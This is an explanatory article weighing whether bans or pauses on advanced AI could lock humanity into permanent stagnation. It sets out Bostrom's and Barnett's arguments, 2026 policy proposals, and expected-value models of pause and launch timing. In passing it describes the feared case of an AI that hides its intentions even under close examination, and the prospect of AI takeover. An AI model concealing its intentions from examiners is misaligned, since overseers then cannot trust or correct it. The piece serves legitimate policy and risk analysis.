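# Permanent technological stagnation as a possible result of overly cautious AI governance

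## What permanent stagnation means and how AI rules could lead to it

Permanent technological stagnation is a possible future in which humanity survives but never comes near the technological capabilities it could have reached. Philosophers who study threats to humanity's future group it with extinction. It entered the debate about artificial intelligence in the 2020s, when lawmakers and AI companies began to discuss slowing or banning the most advanced systems, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some writers fear that such restrictions could become permanent and cost humanity most of its future. Others reply that a halt, unlike extinction, is reversible because a government can lift it. A few would welcome a permanent halt.

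### Existential catastrophe and its four classes

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, placed such events on a grid. One axis is scope, running from a single person to nearly all future generations. The other is severity, running from barely noticeable to "crushing", by which he meant death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Existential risks are crushing and reach across almost every generation to come. A risk can meet both tests without killing anyone, and Bostrom pointed out that most earlier discussion had looked only at extinction. He set out four classes:

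- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

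All four depend on technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. Bostrom suggests that a mature civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, rework human biology and build superintelligent minds. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever it later becomes.

Stagnation comes in three forms. In unrecovered collapse, civilisation loses much of its present technology and never regains it. In recurrent collapse, it falls and recovers in an endless cycle. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. Bostrom thought that the rapid change of modern times made a plateau look less imminent, but he could imagine one in which "a stable global regime blocks further technological change". The fear about AI governance is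 a more detailed version of this plateau scenario.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By that standard, a world that permanently renounced technological progress would have suffered one, even if its people chose this freely and lived contentedly, because they could never become much more than they already were. A world that stopped for a thousand years but kept the ability to start again would have postponed its potential without destroying it. Such a pause becomes a catastrophe through lock-in, when a state of affairs becomes so hard to change that it lasts indefinitely.

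### Two kinds of risk and two moral views

Postponement is harmless to the long-term future only if humanity survives it. Background risks, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroids, accumulate for as long as the present situation lasts. If they total a steady 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*, or about 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years. The 0.1% rate is illustrative but not unreasonable. It comes to a little under 10% a century, and Bostrom reported that typical estimates of total existential risk for this century ran from 10% to 20%. However, his total included machine intelligence, a risk that a successful halt would remove, and he stressed that all such estimates rest heavily on judgement.

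Transition risk is the one-time danger of moving to a new technology, in this case launching superintelligence. Delay alone does not increase it. If a launch carries a 10% chance of catastrophe now, it carries the same chance next year or in fifty years, unless people use the time to make it safer, or waste the time and then launch in a hurry. Waiting therefore adds to background risk but may reduce transition risk, and much of the argument about pausing AI is about how much of the first to accept in order to reduce the second. If a pandemic killed everyone during a long halt, the result would count as extinction, not stagnation. A restriction on AI can still deprive humanity of its future without lasting forever, if it lasts until humanity dies out.

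How bad any of this would be depends on whose welfare counts. The impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever exist. Bostrom adopts a simple version, in which a life of given length and quality has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. To illustrate the stakes, he uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all future human history.

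The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On that view, going from 99% of people dying to 100% adds the deaths of the last 1%, which is a terrible loss but of the same kind as the earlier deaths. The two views also disagree about what is wrong with a long halt to AI. Someone who holds the impersonal view can accept a delay of centuries if it makes the eventual outcome safer, and fears only a permanent halt. For a sixty-year-old who hopes that AI will help cure the diseases of old age, a fifty-year moratorium is nearly as bad as a permanent ban.

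### Slower progress, one blocked technology, and an end to progress

Writers on both sides tend to conflate three outcomes that differ enormously in severity. The mildest is slower progress. If safety testing means that each new generation of AI takes two years instead of one, everything still arrives, but later. The second is the permanent loss of a single technology. Many countries restrict human cloning, for example, and the rest of biology has continued without it. The worst is a general end to progress, which is the only one of the three that meets the definition of permanent stagnation.

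A permanent ban on superintelligence would directly block only one technology. The argument that it would cause general stagnation requires a further premise, and there are two candidates. The first is that developing most other technologies depends on advanced AI, so human researchers working without it would never come near the maximum level of capability. The second is that enforcing the ban would require governments to restrict so much else, particularly computer chips and published research, that progress in general would stop. These premises are not absurd, but they are not obviously true either. Superintelligent minds appear on Bostrom's list of what a mature civilisation could build, so a world that kept the ban would lack at least one item. But his definition of maturity requires only capabilities *close* to the maximum, and how close a civilisation could get without superintelligence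 is an open question.

The premise that progress in other fields depends on AI has recently become somewhat more plausible. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), described frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, as independently solving complex, multistep problems and writing their own internal code. The more research such systems do, the more a ban on them would slow every other field. A ban only on superintelligence, which would exceed these models in capability, would let that research continue. Whether a ban would lead to stagnation therefore depends heavily on which systems it covers.

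### Three routes to an indefinite halt

A permanent ban could come about without anyone intending it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett described three ways this could happen.

Governments could pass an explicit ban out of a broad fear of AI, like the fear many people now have of human cloning.

They could also impose a moratorium, a halt meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met, and then keep extending it, as Barnett said Germany did with a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011. He thought extension would be the default for AI, for several reasons. If the law required companies to prove their systems safe, he doubted they could do so in six months, in decades, or "perhaps even centuries", because the most feared danger is an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. A halt would also create a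 "compute overhang", in which computing power kept accumulating and developers could use all of it at once when the halt ended, so capabilities might leap almost overnight. Lawmakers who expected that leap would hesitate to end the halt, and would hesitate more the longer it had lasted. Other groups could also support the pause for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs.

The remaining route is for regulators to make the rules so strict that nobody can comply, even without a formal ban. Barnett compares this with American nuclear power, where building a new plant is legal but hardly anyone does it.

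The argument about proof depends on the law requiring actual proof. Regulators approve medicines and aircraft on evidence that falls well short of proof. A law that required similar evidence for AI would not make the halt permanent, though it might let through the deceptive system that the halt was supposed to stop.

Barnett gave a chance of between 10% and 50% that "our society" would impose legal restrictions on AI development that prevent advanced AI from proliferating for more than ten years beyond when it would have spread without restrictions. The restrictions would also have to lack a fixed, predictable expiry date, "without necessarily lasting forever". A halt that delayed AI by eleven years and was then repealed would count, so the estimate is easy to misquote as the chance of a permanent halt. On a literal reading, the restrictions might also include an arrangement that let one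 government laboratory have advanced AI and keep it from everyone else. The estimate is Barnett's personal judgement and isn't based on a model, and its wide range makes it a fairly weak claim.

Barnett's range covers only the chance that such a restriction is put in place. The chance of permanent stagnation is that figure multiplied by the chance that the restriction is never lifted and never fails, and then by the chance that a world without advanced AI stops progressing in general. With 30%, the middle of his range, and purely illustrative values of 10% and 50% for the other two probabilities, the result is 1.5%. If both of those were 80%, it would be about 19%. Most of the disagreement is about these last two probabilities, for which Barnett gave no figures.

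### Where things stand in December 2026

Barnett observed in 2023 that hardly anyone in the AI risk community had demanded strict and immediate regulation before 2022. He inferred that such calls would grow more numerous and intense as AI improved, and they have. One American bill, unveiled by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026, includes elements of all three of his routes. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), it would explicitly and permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, so the pause would have no fixed end date. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, which would amount to a ban if officials never granted it. The bill defines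 superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition is loose enough that a strict official could apply it to many systems.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that since the November midterm elections, Sanders has declared a national emergency over AI and again urged a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign group ControlAI also calls for a ban. Some proposed bans would not necessarily be permanent. A widely signed statement of October 2025 and a draft treaty by AI governance researchers both include conditions for lifting the ban.

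In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs then endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the most detailed plan, which involves outside evaluators inside the companies and coordination between governments, including China's. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general idea, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Altman said explicitly that "pacing" does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. These proposals would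 lead to slower progress, the mildest of the outcomes above, and are far less restrictive than the Sanders bill.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia oppose a coordinated slowdown. Huamani quotes them as arguing that each company should set its own pace, and Huang sees no need for new laws. President Donald Trump also rejects a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes this to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China that the United States must win. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for an agreement among nations that humans must always retain control over AI systems, which is different from a slowdown or a ban (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

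Existing law is much milder than most of these proposals. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, places duties on the makers of general-purpose models but does not halt their work. California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and its governor ordered officials in September to implement it faster, ABC News reports. Congress has not enacted a pause or a ban, and its AI bills are still in committee. The Democrats, who take over Congress in January, want to act, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill they pass will have to survive a presidential veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the American patchwork of AI rules to continue, with a single federal standard as a possibility.

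## First view: a permanent restriction would destroy most of the future's value

The first view is that a permanent ban on advanced AI could cost humanity almost as much as extinction would. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the value the future could hold depends on technology far better than today's.
2. Humanity needs advanced AI to develop that technology.
3. Governments might never lift a restriction on advanced AI.
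4. Restricting advanced AI therefore risks a loss comparable to extinction.

Few writers defend the whole argument, but Bostrom defends its first premise. He argues that mature technology would use matter and energy far more efficiently than ours does, and that space settlement would put far more of both within reach, so together they could support enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He also makes the comparison in the argument's conclusion, rating permanent stagnation as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

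Wolajacy (2026) gives a blunt version of the second premise in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than taking a moderate existential risk, and writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The line reverses the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

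The third premise comes mainly from Barnett. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he imagined a world government strong enough to maintain a halt for centuries, whose citizens came to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. Eventually, some outside shock might kill everyone. He found it "somewhat paradoxical" that people who worry about existential risk would promote a regime with a significant chance of ending this way. But he also wrote that he did not consider these scenarios particularly plausible.

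People can accept the first premise and still want a halt. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written with Soares, says that the two would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They reject the idea that the choice is now or never. In their view a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill everyone, so hurrying would deliver none of the benefits. Their quarrel with wolajacy is about the odds, and hardly at all about what kind of future is worth wanting. (Some people do reject technological maturity as a goal, and for them the argument fails at the first step.)

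### What "Astronomical Waste" implies about delay

The first premise depends on how large the future could be. Bostrom began with a deliberately modest estimate that Earth could support about 10^16 more lives of normal length if it stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. With space settlement, his estimate rises to at least 10^34 years of biological human life. Assuming most future minds run on computers, he put the lower bound at 10^54 years of experience, or about 10^52 ordinary lives.

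How much stagnation would lose depends heavily on which of these numbers one uses. On either of the larger figures, a civilisation that never leaves Earth achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible, even if it lasts a billion years. On the modest figure, the same civilisation could include all 10^16 lives if it survived that long, and stagnation would mainly deprive people of the improvements that better technology could have made to their lives. The claim that stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction therefore depends heavily on space settlement or digital minds, unless a stagnant civilisation would also die out early.

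In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how much would be lost by reaching such a future late. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people, which means that every second of delay loses roughly 10^14 potential lives. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

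Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay uses up only a small fraction of the time available. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same amount gained by raising the chance of getting there at all by one percentage point. This is why Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a fifty-year moratorium is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in twenty million.

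This would be an overwhelming case for pausing if every pause ended, but a permanent halt would lose all the value that a delay preserves. On the same billion-year assumption, a 1% chance that a halt becomes permanent carries the same expected loss as a certain delay of ten million years. Supporters of a long pause therefore cannot cite Bostrom's figures to show that delay loses little and then treat a small chance of permanence as a detail, because those figures make it by far the largest expected loss from pausing.

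The reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out that Bostrom coined the phrase for the value lost through delay, but writers often use it for the value that extinction would destroy. This loose usage hides the difference between the two.

Barnett identified four assumptions in Bostrom's argument and found none of them overwhelmingly compelling:

- Value rises in proportion to resources, so two galaxies are worth twice as much as one.
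- Humanity could replace everyone now alive with other people at no significant moral cost.
- Delay does not change how good the eventual civilisation would be.
- Welfare in the distant future counts as much as welfare today.

Barnett's best objection is to the assumption about delay. He asked why we should worry so much about giving AI the right values if a million years of cultural and biological evolution would leave the value of civilisation unchanged. This is a good reason to distrust figures in the millions of years, but it has little bearing on a fifty-year halt. Barnett raised these doubts to show that delay does more harm than Bostrom thought, but two of them also weaken the case against a permanent restriction. If a thousand galaxies are worth only a little more than one planet, or if distant welfare counts for much less than present welfare, losing the galaxies forever is a much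 smaller loss.

### How much risk of permanence is worth accepting

A short calculation shows when a restriction is worth the risk that it never ends. Give a good outcome a value of 1, extinction a value of 0, and a permanently restricted world a value of *s*. Let *p* be the chance that AI destroys humanity without a restriction, and *p'* the chance that it does so if governments impose a restriction and later lift it. Let *q* be the chance that they never lift it.

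Without the restriction, the expected value is 1 − *p*. With it, the world is worth *s* with probability *q*, and 1 − *p'* with probability 1 − *q*. The restriction is therefore better when

*qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p'*) > 1 − *p*

Moving the terms in *q* to one side gives *q*(1 − *p'* − *s*) < *p* − *p'*, and so

*q* < (*p* − *p'*) / (1 − *p'* − *s*)

The numerator is the danger that the restriction removes, and the denominator is what humanity loses if the restriction never ends. The last step assumes that lifting the restriction is worth more than keeping it (1 − *p'* > *s*). Otherwise, permanence is no loss, and any restriction that reduces the danger is worthwhile whatever the value of *q*.

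| Risk without restriction | Risk after a temporary restriction | Highest acceptable *q* if the restricted world is worth nothing (*s* = 0) | Highest acceptable *q* if it is worth half (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The restriction halves the danger in every row, but the acceptable chance of permanence with *s* = 0 ranges from 1% to 33%, depending on the starting risk. Two people who agree about how likely a pause is to become permanent can therefore still disagree about whether to pause, because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous. The size of the reduction matters too. A restriction that only cut the risk from 50% to 49% would justify a *q* of about 2%, since most of the danger would remain when it ended.

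The second premise determines *s*. If a world without advanced AI has an even chance of reaching a full good outcome anyway, and is otherwise worth nothing, *s* is 0.5. A restriction that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% is then comfortably worthwhile if it has a 10% chance of being permanent. If *s* is only 0.2, the same restriction is worthwhile only when the chance of permanence is below 14%, so at 80% it fails badly. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has a reliable way to measure any of them.

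The formula also treats *p'* and *q* as fixed, when both depend on how long the halt lasts. Barnett expects the benefits of extra time to shrink and the drawbacks to grow as a pause goes on. If a halt has already reduced the risk to 10% and another decade would bring it down to 9%, that decade raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 91%. With *s* = 0, the extra decade is worth having only if it carries less than about a 1.1% chance of making permanent a halt that would otherwise have ended. A first decade that halved the risk could justify a far larger chance of this. So under the formula, a short halt might be worthwhile and a long one not, even for somebody who thinks AI is very dangerous.

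Background risk is also missing. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) includes it. In one example, the risk from launching a superintelligent system falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the launch risk falls to about 1%, which takes a little under thirty years if it starts at 20%. The best policy in this example is a halt of a few decades, much longer than most governments would contemplate but far from permanent.

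Under the model, individuals might also want to launch sooner, because most people care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and their own chance of dying in a given year is much higher than 0.1% once they are old. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year would do best to accept a launch risk of about 9%, if they cared only about their own survival and a successful launch would save them. Bostrom revisited the timing question from the perspective of individual survival in 2026.

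Restrictions can also do harm while they last, which the formula captures only if *p'* includes that harm. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who is writing in a personal capacity, worries that international restraint could concentrate power and give up ground to authoritarian regimes. A badly executed halt could also produce a political backlash, or let capability build up and then arrive before society has adapted to it. If such effects made *p'* larger than *p*, the restriction would not be worth even a tiny chance of permanence, unless the restricted world was itself better than taking the risk.

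Carlsmith nevertheless supports "building the brakes", meaning giving humanity the ability to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He says that opponents who admit humanity needs restraint to survive some realistic scenarios are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. His proposal is easier to justify under the formula than an early ban, because governments would halt AI only after strong evidence of danger, when *p* was high. If a halt removes much of the danger, a high *p* can justify a substantial chance that it becomes permanent, whereas a ban imposed when *p* is 2% is justified only if that chance is very small.

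The scale from 0 to 1 leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which AI keeps people alive in misery. Including them would strengthen the case for restriction, unless permanent enforcement could produce a regime about as bad. The scale also leaves out the possibility that AI systems that replaced humanity would live valuable lives. For anyone who expects that, an AI takeover is worth more than 0, and restriction is harder to justify.

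### Is advanced AI necessary?

The second premise, that humanity needs advanced AI, is the weakest. Bostrom's definition of technological maturity does not specify who or what must do the inventing. Humans got from stone tools to spacecraft without AI, and no known principle determines where their progress must end.

Human research without superintelligence would certainly be slower. One commenter on Barnett's essay guessed that a world free of ageing and death might be 50 to 100 years away with superintelligence and 1,000 years or more without it. That difference is decisive for people alive today but small relative to the long-term future. Even if human research took an extra 100,000 years to reach maturity, the delay would take up only 0.01% of a billion-year future. The argument depends on unaided research never reaching maturity, but most of the evidence offered for it concerns speed.

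A slow route works only if humanity survives long enough to complete it. At a constant background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is less than one in 20,000, so slowness would then destroy nearly all the value. But the risk might not stay constant for so long. Bostrom thinks natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes pose an extremely small risk over a century, and that most of the danger comes from technologies people may invent, including advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence. The second premise is much stronger if a world without advanced AI could not control the other technologies, but whether it could is a large, separate question.

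Some problems may also be too complicated for any number of human researchers, however long they work. Genetic selection, gene editing or implants that connect brains to computers might raise human intelligence well above its present range, and some supporters of a long AI pause want to use the time for this. This is a real alternative, but a society cautious enough to forbid advanced AI for thousands of years could easily forbid enhanced humans as well. Barnett includes the moratoriums on editing inheritable human genes among the restrictions that became indefinite bans. The ban on AI might also cover whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer, if an emulation ran faster than a biological brain and made thousands of copies of itself.

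Narrower AI is a more promising substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biomedical research, such as work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, can continue without superintelligence, and that AI systems built for specific tasks can speed it up. This is a good answer to the claim that sick people need superintelligence, but it does not show that narrow AI could take civilisation to technological maturity. Self-replicating space probes, for instance, would need very capable software because they would have to work for years too far away for humans to correct them in time. Even so, that software would perhaps not need to be smarter than a good human engineer.

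The second premise is most plausible for a broad ban and fairly weak for a ban on superintelligence alone. Barnett uses "advanced AI" for any system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of equivalent human thinking. Permanently banning all such systems would deprive every field of cheap research labour, and it is at least plausible that some would never recover.

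However, continued research would make either ban harder to enforce. Better computers and methods would let more and more people build the forbidden systems, and Barnett thinks stopping them would eventually require governments to police the exchange of ideas. It is hard to imagine a world that advances in every other field for a hundred thousand years without ever building superintelligence. Either somebody builds it, or the enforcers suppress so much other research that civilisation stagnates anyway, and the argument no longer needs its second premise.

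### Could AI development restart after a halt?

Barnett's routes to permanence all involve governments keeping a restriction in force. Wolajacy suggests that AI might not be built even after governments lifted the restriction. The essay describes two fundamental forces behind AI progress. One is Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer hardware, which depends on the general progress of civilisation. The other is the rapid growth of investment, which works over shorter periods and depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment.

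According to wolajacy, investment accounts for most of the recent acceleration, and progress no longer looks exponential after controlling for spending. A pause would frighten investors, who had just been alarmed by a much narrower shock that the essay calls the "Jensen Huang crisis", after Nvidia's chief executive. Wolajacy therefore expects a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long collapse in funding and interest, after which only Moore's law would drive progress. On this view, the present boom may be the best chance humanity will ever have to build superintelligence.

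The part about investors is believable. Companies borrow to build data centres because they expect to earn the money back, and they couldn't expect that under a legal halt of unknown length. So a pause that a government planned for two years might well last ten.

It is much harder to show that a delay would be permanent. Barnett reports that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even at the slower rate, computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper in thirty years. A project that needs $10 billion of computing today would then need about $10 million, which many companies and universities could raise without an investment boom. Hardware progress might slow if AI companies stopped buying chips, and a ban that covered chips could slow it further, but slower progress would only lengthen the wait. AI funding also recovered after the AI winters of the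 1970s and late 1980s, although no government had banned the work during those periods.

The argument from lost momentum also partly conflicts with Barnett's worry that a compute overhang would make governments afraid to end a halt. Barnett fears that the restart would be too sudden, while wolajacy expects investment to disappear and the restart to be too weak. If investment did collapse, companies would build fewer chips and the leap would be smaller, making it easier for a nervous government to lift the restriction. A halt could cause both problems to some degree, but a greater loss of investment should mean a smaller overhang.

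The break-even condition shows how much wolajacy has to establish. Suppose a halt would cut the danger from 20% to 10%. Even if a world without superintelligence were worth nothing, lost momentum would outweigh that benefit only if it created more than an 11% chance that nobody ever built superintelligence. A thirty-year funding shortage followed by a recovery would matter very little on the impersonal view.

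Three weeks before wolajacy's essay, the AI researcher Katja Grace argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that a stop was unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compared those who fear permanence to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she wrote, people will probably not forget about it. She also thought that people with this fear were assuming that today's society is far more capable of acting than any later one. She described her points as very quickly written and said she might be missing something on this question. Her reply is a good answer to the claim about momentum, because investors who remember a hugely profitable technology would have strong reasons to return to it. It is weaker against Barnett's imagined world government, whose citizens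 might remember advanced AI and be glad that nobody was allowed to build it.

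## Second view: delay costs the lives of people now living

A thirty-year delay matters very little on the impersonal view, but more than a billion people now alive would die during it. The second view treats those deaths as the main harm of restricting AI.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this view in the most detail. He asks when developers should launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. "Astronomical Waste" addressed a different question, and he does not retract his argument there that safety matters far more than speed. He adopts this person-affecting view as one way of looking at the problem, leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, and states that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

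### Why Bostrom compares AI to surgery

Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during the operation but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom wrote "If nobody builds it, everyone dies" months before wolajacy used nearly the same line.

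His simplest model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that did what people wanted would develop therapies to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

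(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means when *x* is below about 97%. The cutoff depends on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch added only 20 years, giving people 60 years instead of 40, the cutoff would be 33%.

Bostrom told one reader that using this model to call a 97% risk acceptable could be "highly misleading". The model shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and it omits the option of waiting until a launch is safer.

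### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the danger, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time uses these quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
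- *g* is the fraction by which safety work reduces that probability each year.
- *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) is the same rate of improvement in continuous form, so that after *t* years the risk is *p*₀e^(−*rt*).

The expected number of remaining years of life, if the launch happens at time *t*, is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the years people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch time:

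*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

If safety improves by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and (*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁) is about 5.37. With an initial risk of 20%, the quantity in brackets is 1.074, its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. With an initial risk of 50%, the same steps give 9.4 years.

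| Yearly safety improvement | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, which corrects an error found by a reader who rebuilt the model.) Waits are short both when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon finished, and when it barely improves, because waiting achieves little.

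Under the same formula, the best time to launch is when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which is about 19% if safety improves by 10% a year. The risk remaining at launch is the same whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses almost the same mathematics. Setting *m*₁ to zero and *m*₀ to Binder's 0.1% yearly chance of extinction turns Bostrom's formula into Binder's and lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly thirty years. The waits differ so much because Bostrom counts every death during the delay, while Binder counts only extinction.

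The result therefore depends heavily on the death rate, and 2.5% is too high for the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. His model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. Whether to wait another year depends on how many people will die in that year. At 0.8%, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years, or perhaps ten as today's population ages. The paper's other waiting times mostly assume 2.5% too, so they are probably too short even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

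### What else changes the waiting time

Bostrom adds several refinements, and the table shows their effect when safety improves by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
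| The same, and people are averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes distant centuries of life less valuable, which weakens the case for hurrying, but it has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a 3% discount rate, 40 more years of life are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the highest risk at which launching is still the better choice falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk were 50% and safety work could not reduce it, never launching would be best. A person who cares only about people now alive could therefore reasonably support a permanent ban.

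Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Bostrom represents this aversion to gambling by making each extra year worth less the longer a life already is.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year, roughly the risk in one's late eighties, should be willing to launch once the risk from launching is below about 48%. Someone with a 0.5% chance of dying this year should wait until it is below about 4%. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

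A person who thinks seventy years is a full life would conclude the opposite, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom replies that people value old age less because it usually brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

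### Longer lives matter more than greater wealth

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's models comes from longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones, examines how much risk would be worth taking for wealth alone (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024).

Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States today at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as this multiple is below 10, which is the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. The multiple rises as people get richer, because each year of life becomes worth more to them compared with extra consumption. When it eventually reaches 10, they should stop using the AI.

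When that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the welfare people can get from consumption has an upper limit. They should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the threshold drops to 5, already below the current multiple of 6, and they should not use the AI at all.

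Jones also considers a single gamble, with all the risk at the start. He compares AI that only speeds up growth with AI that also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. These are the highest extinction risks worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

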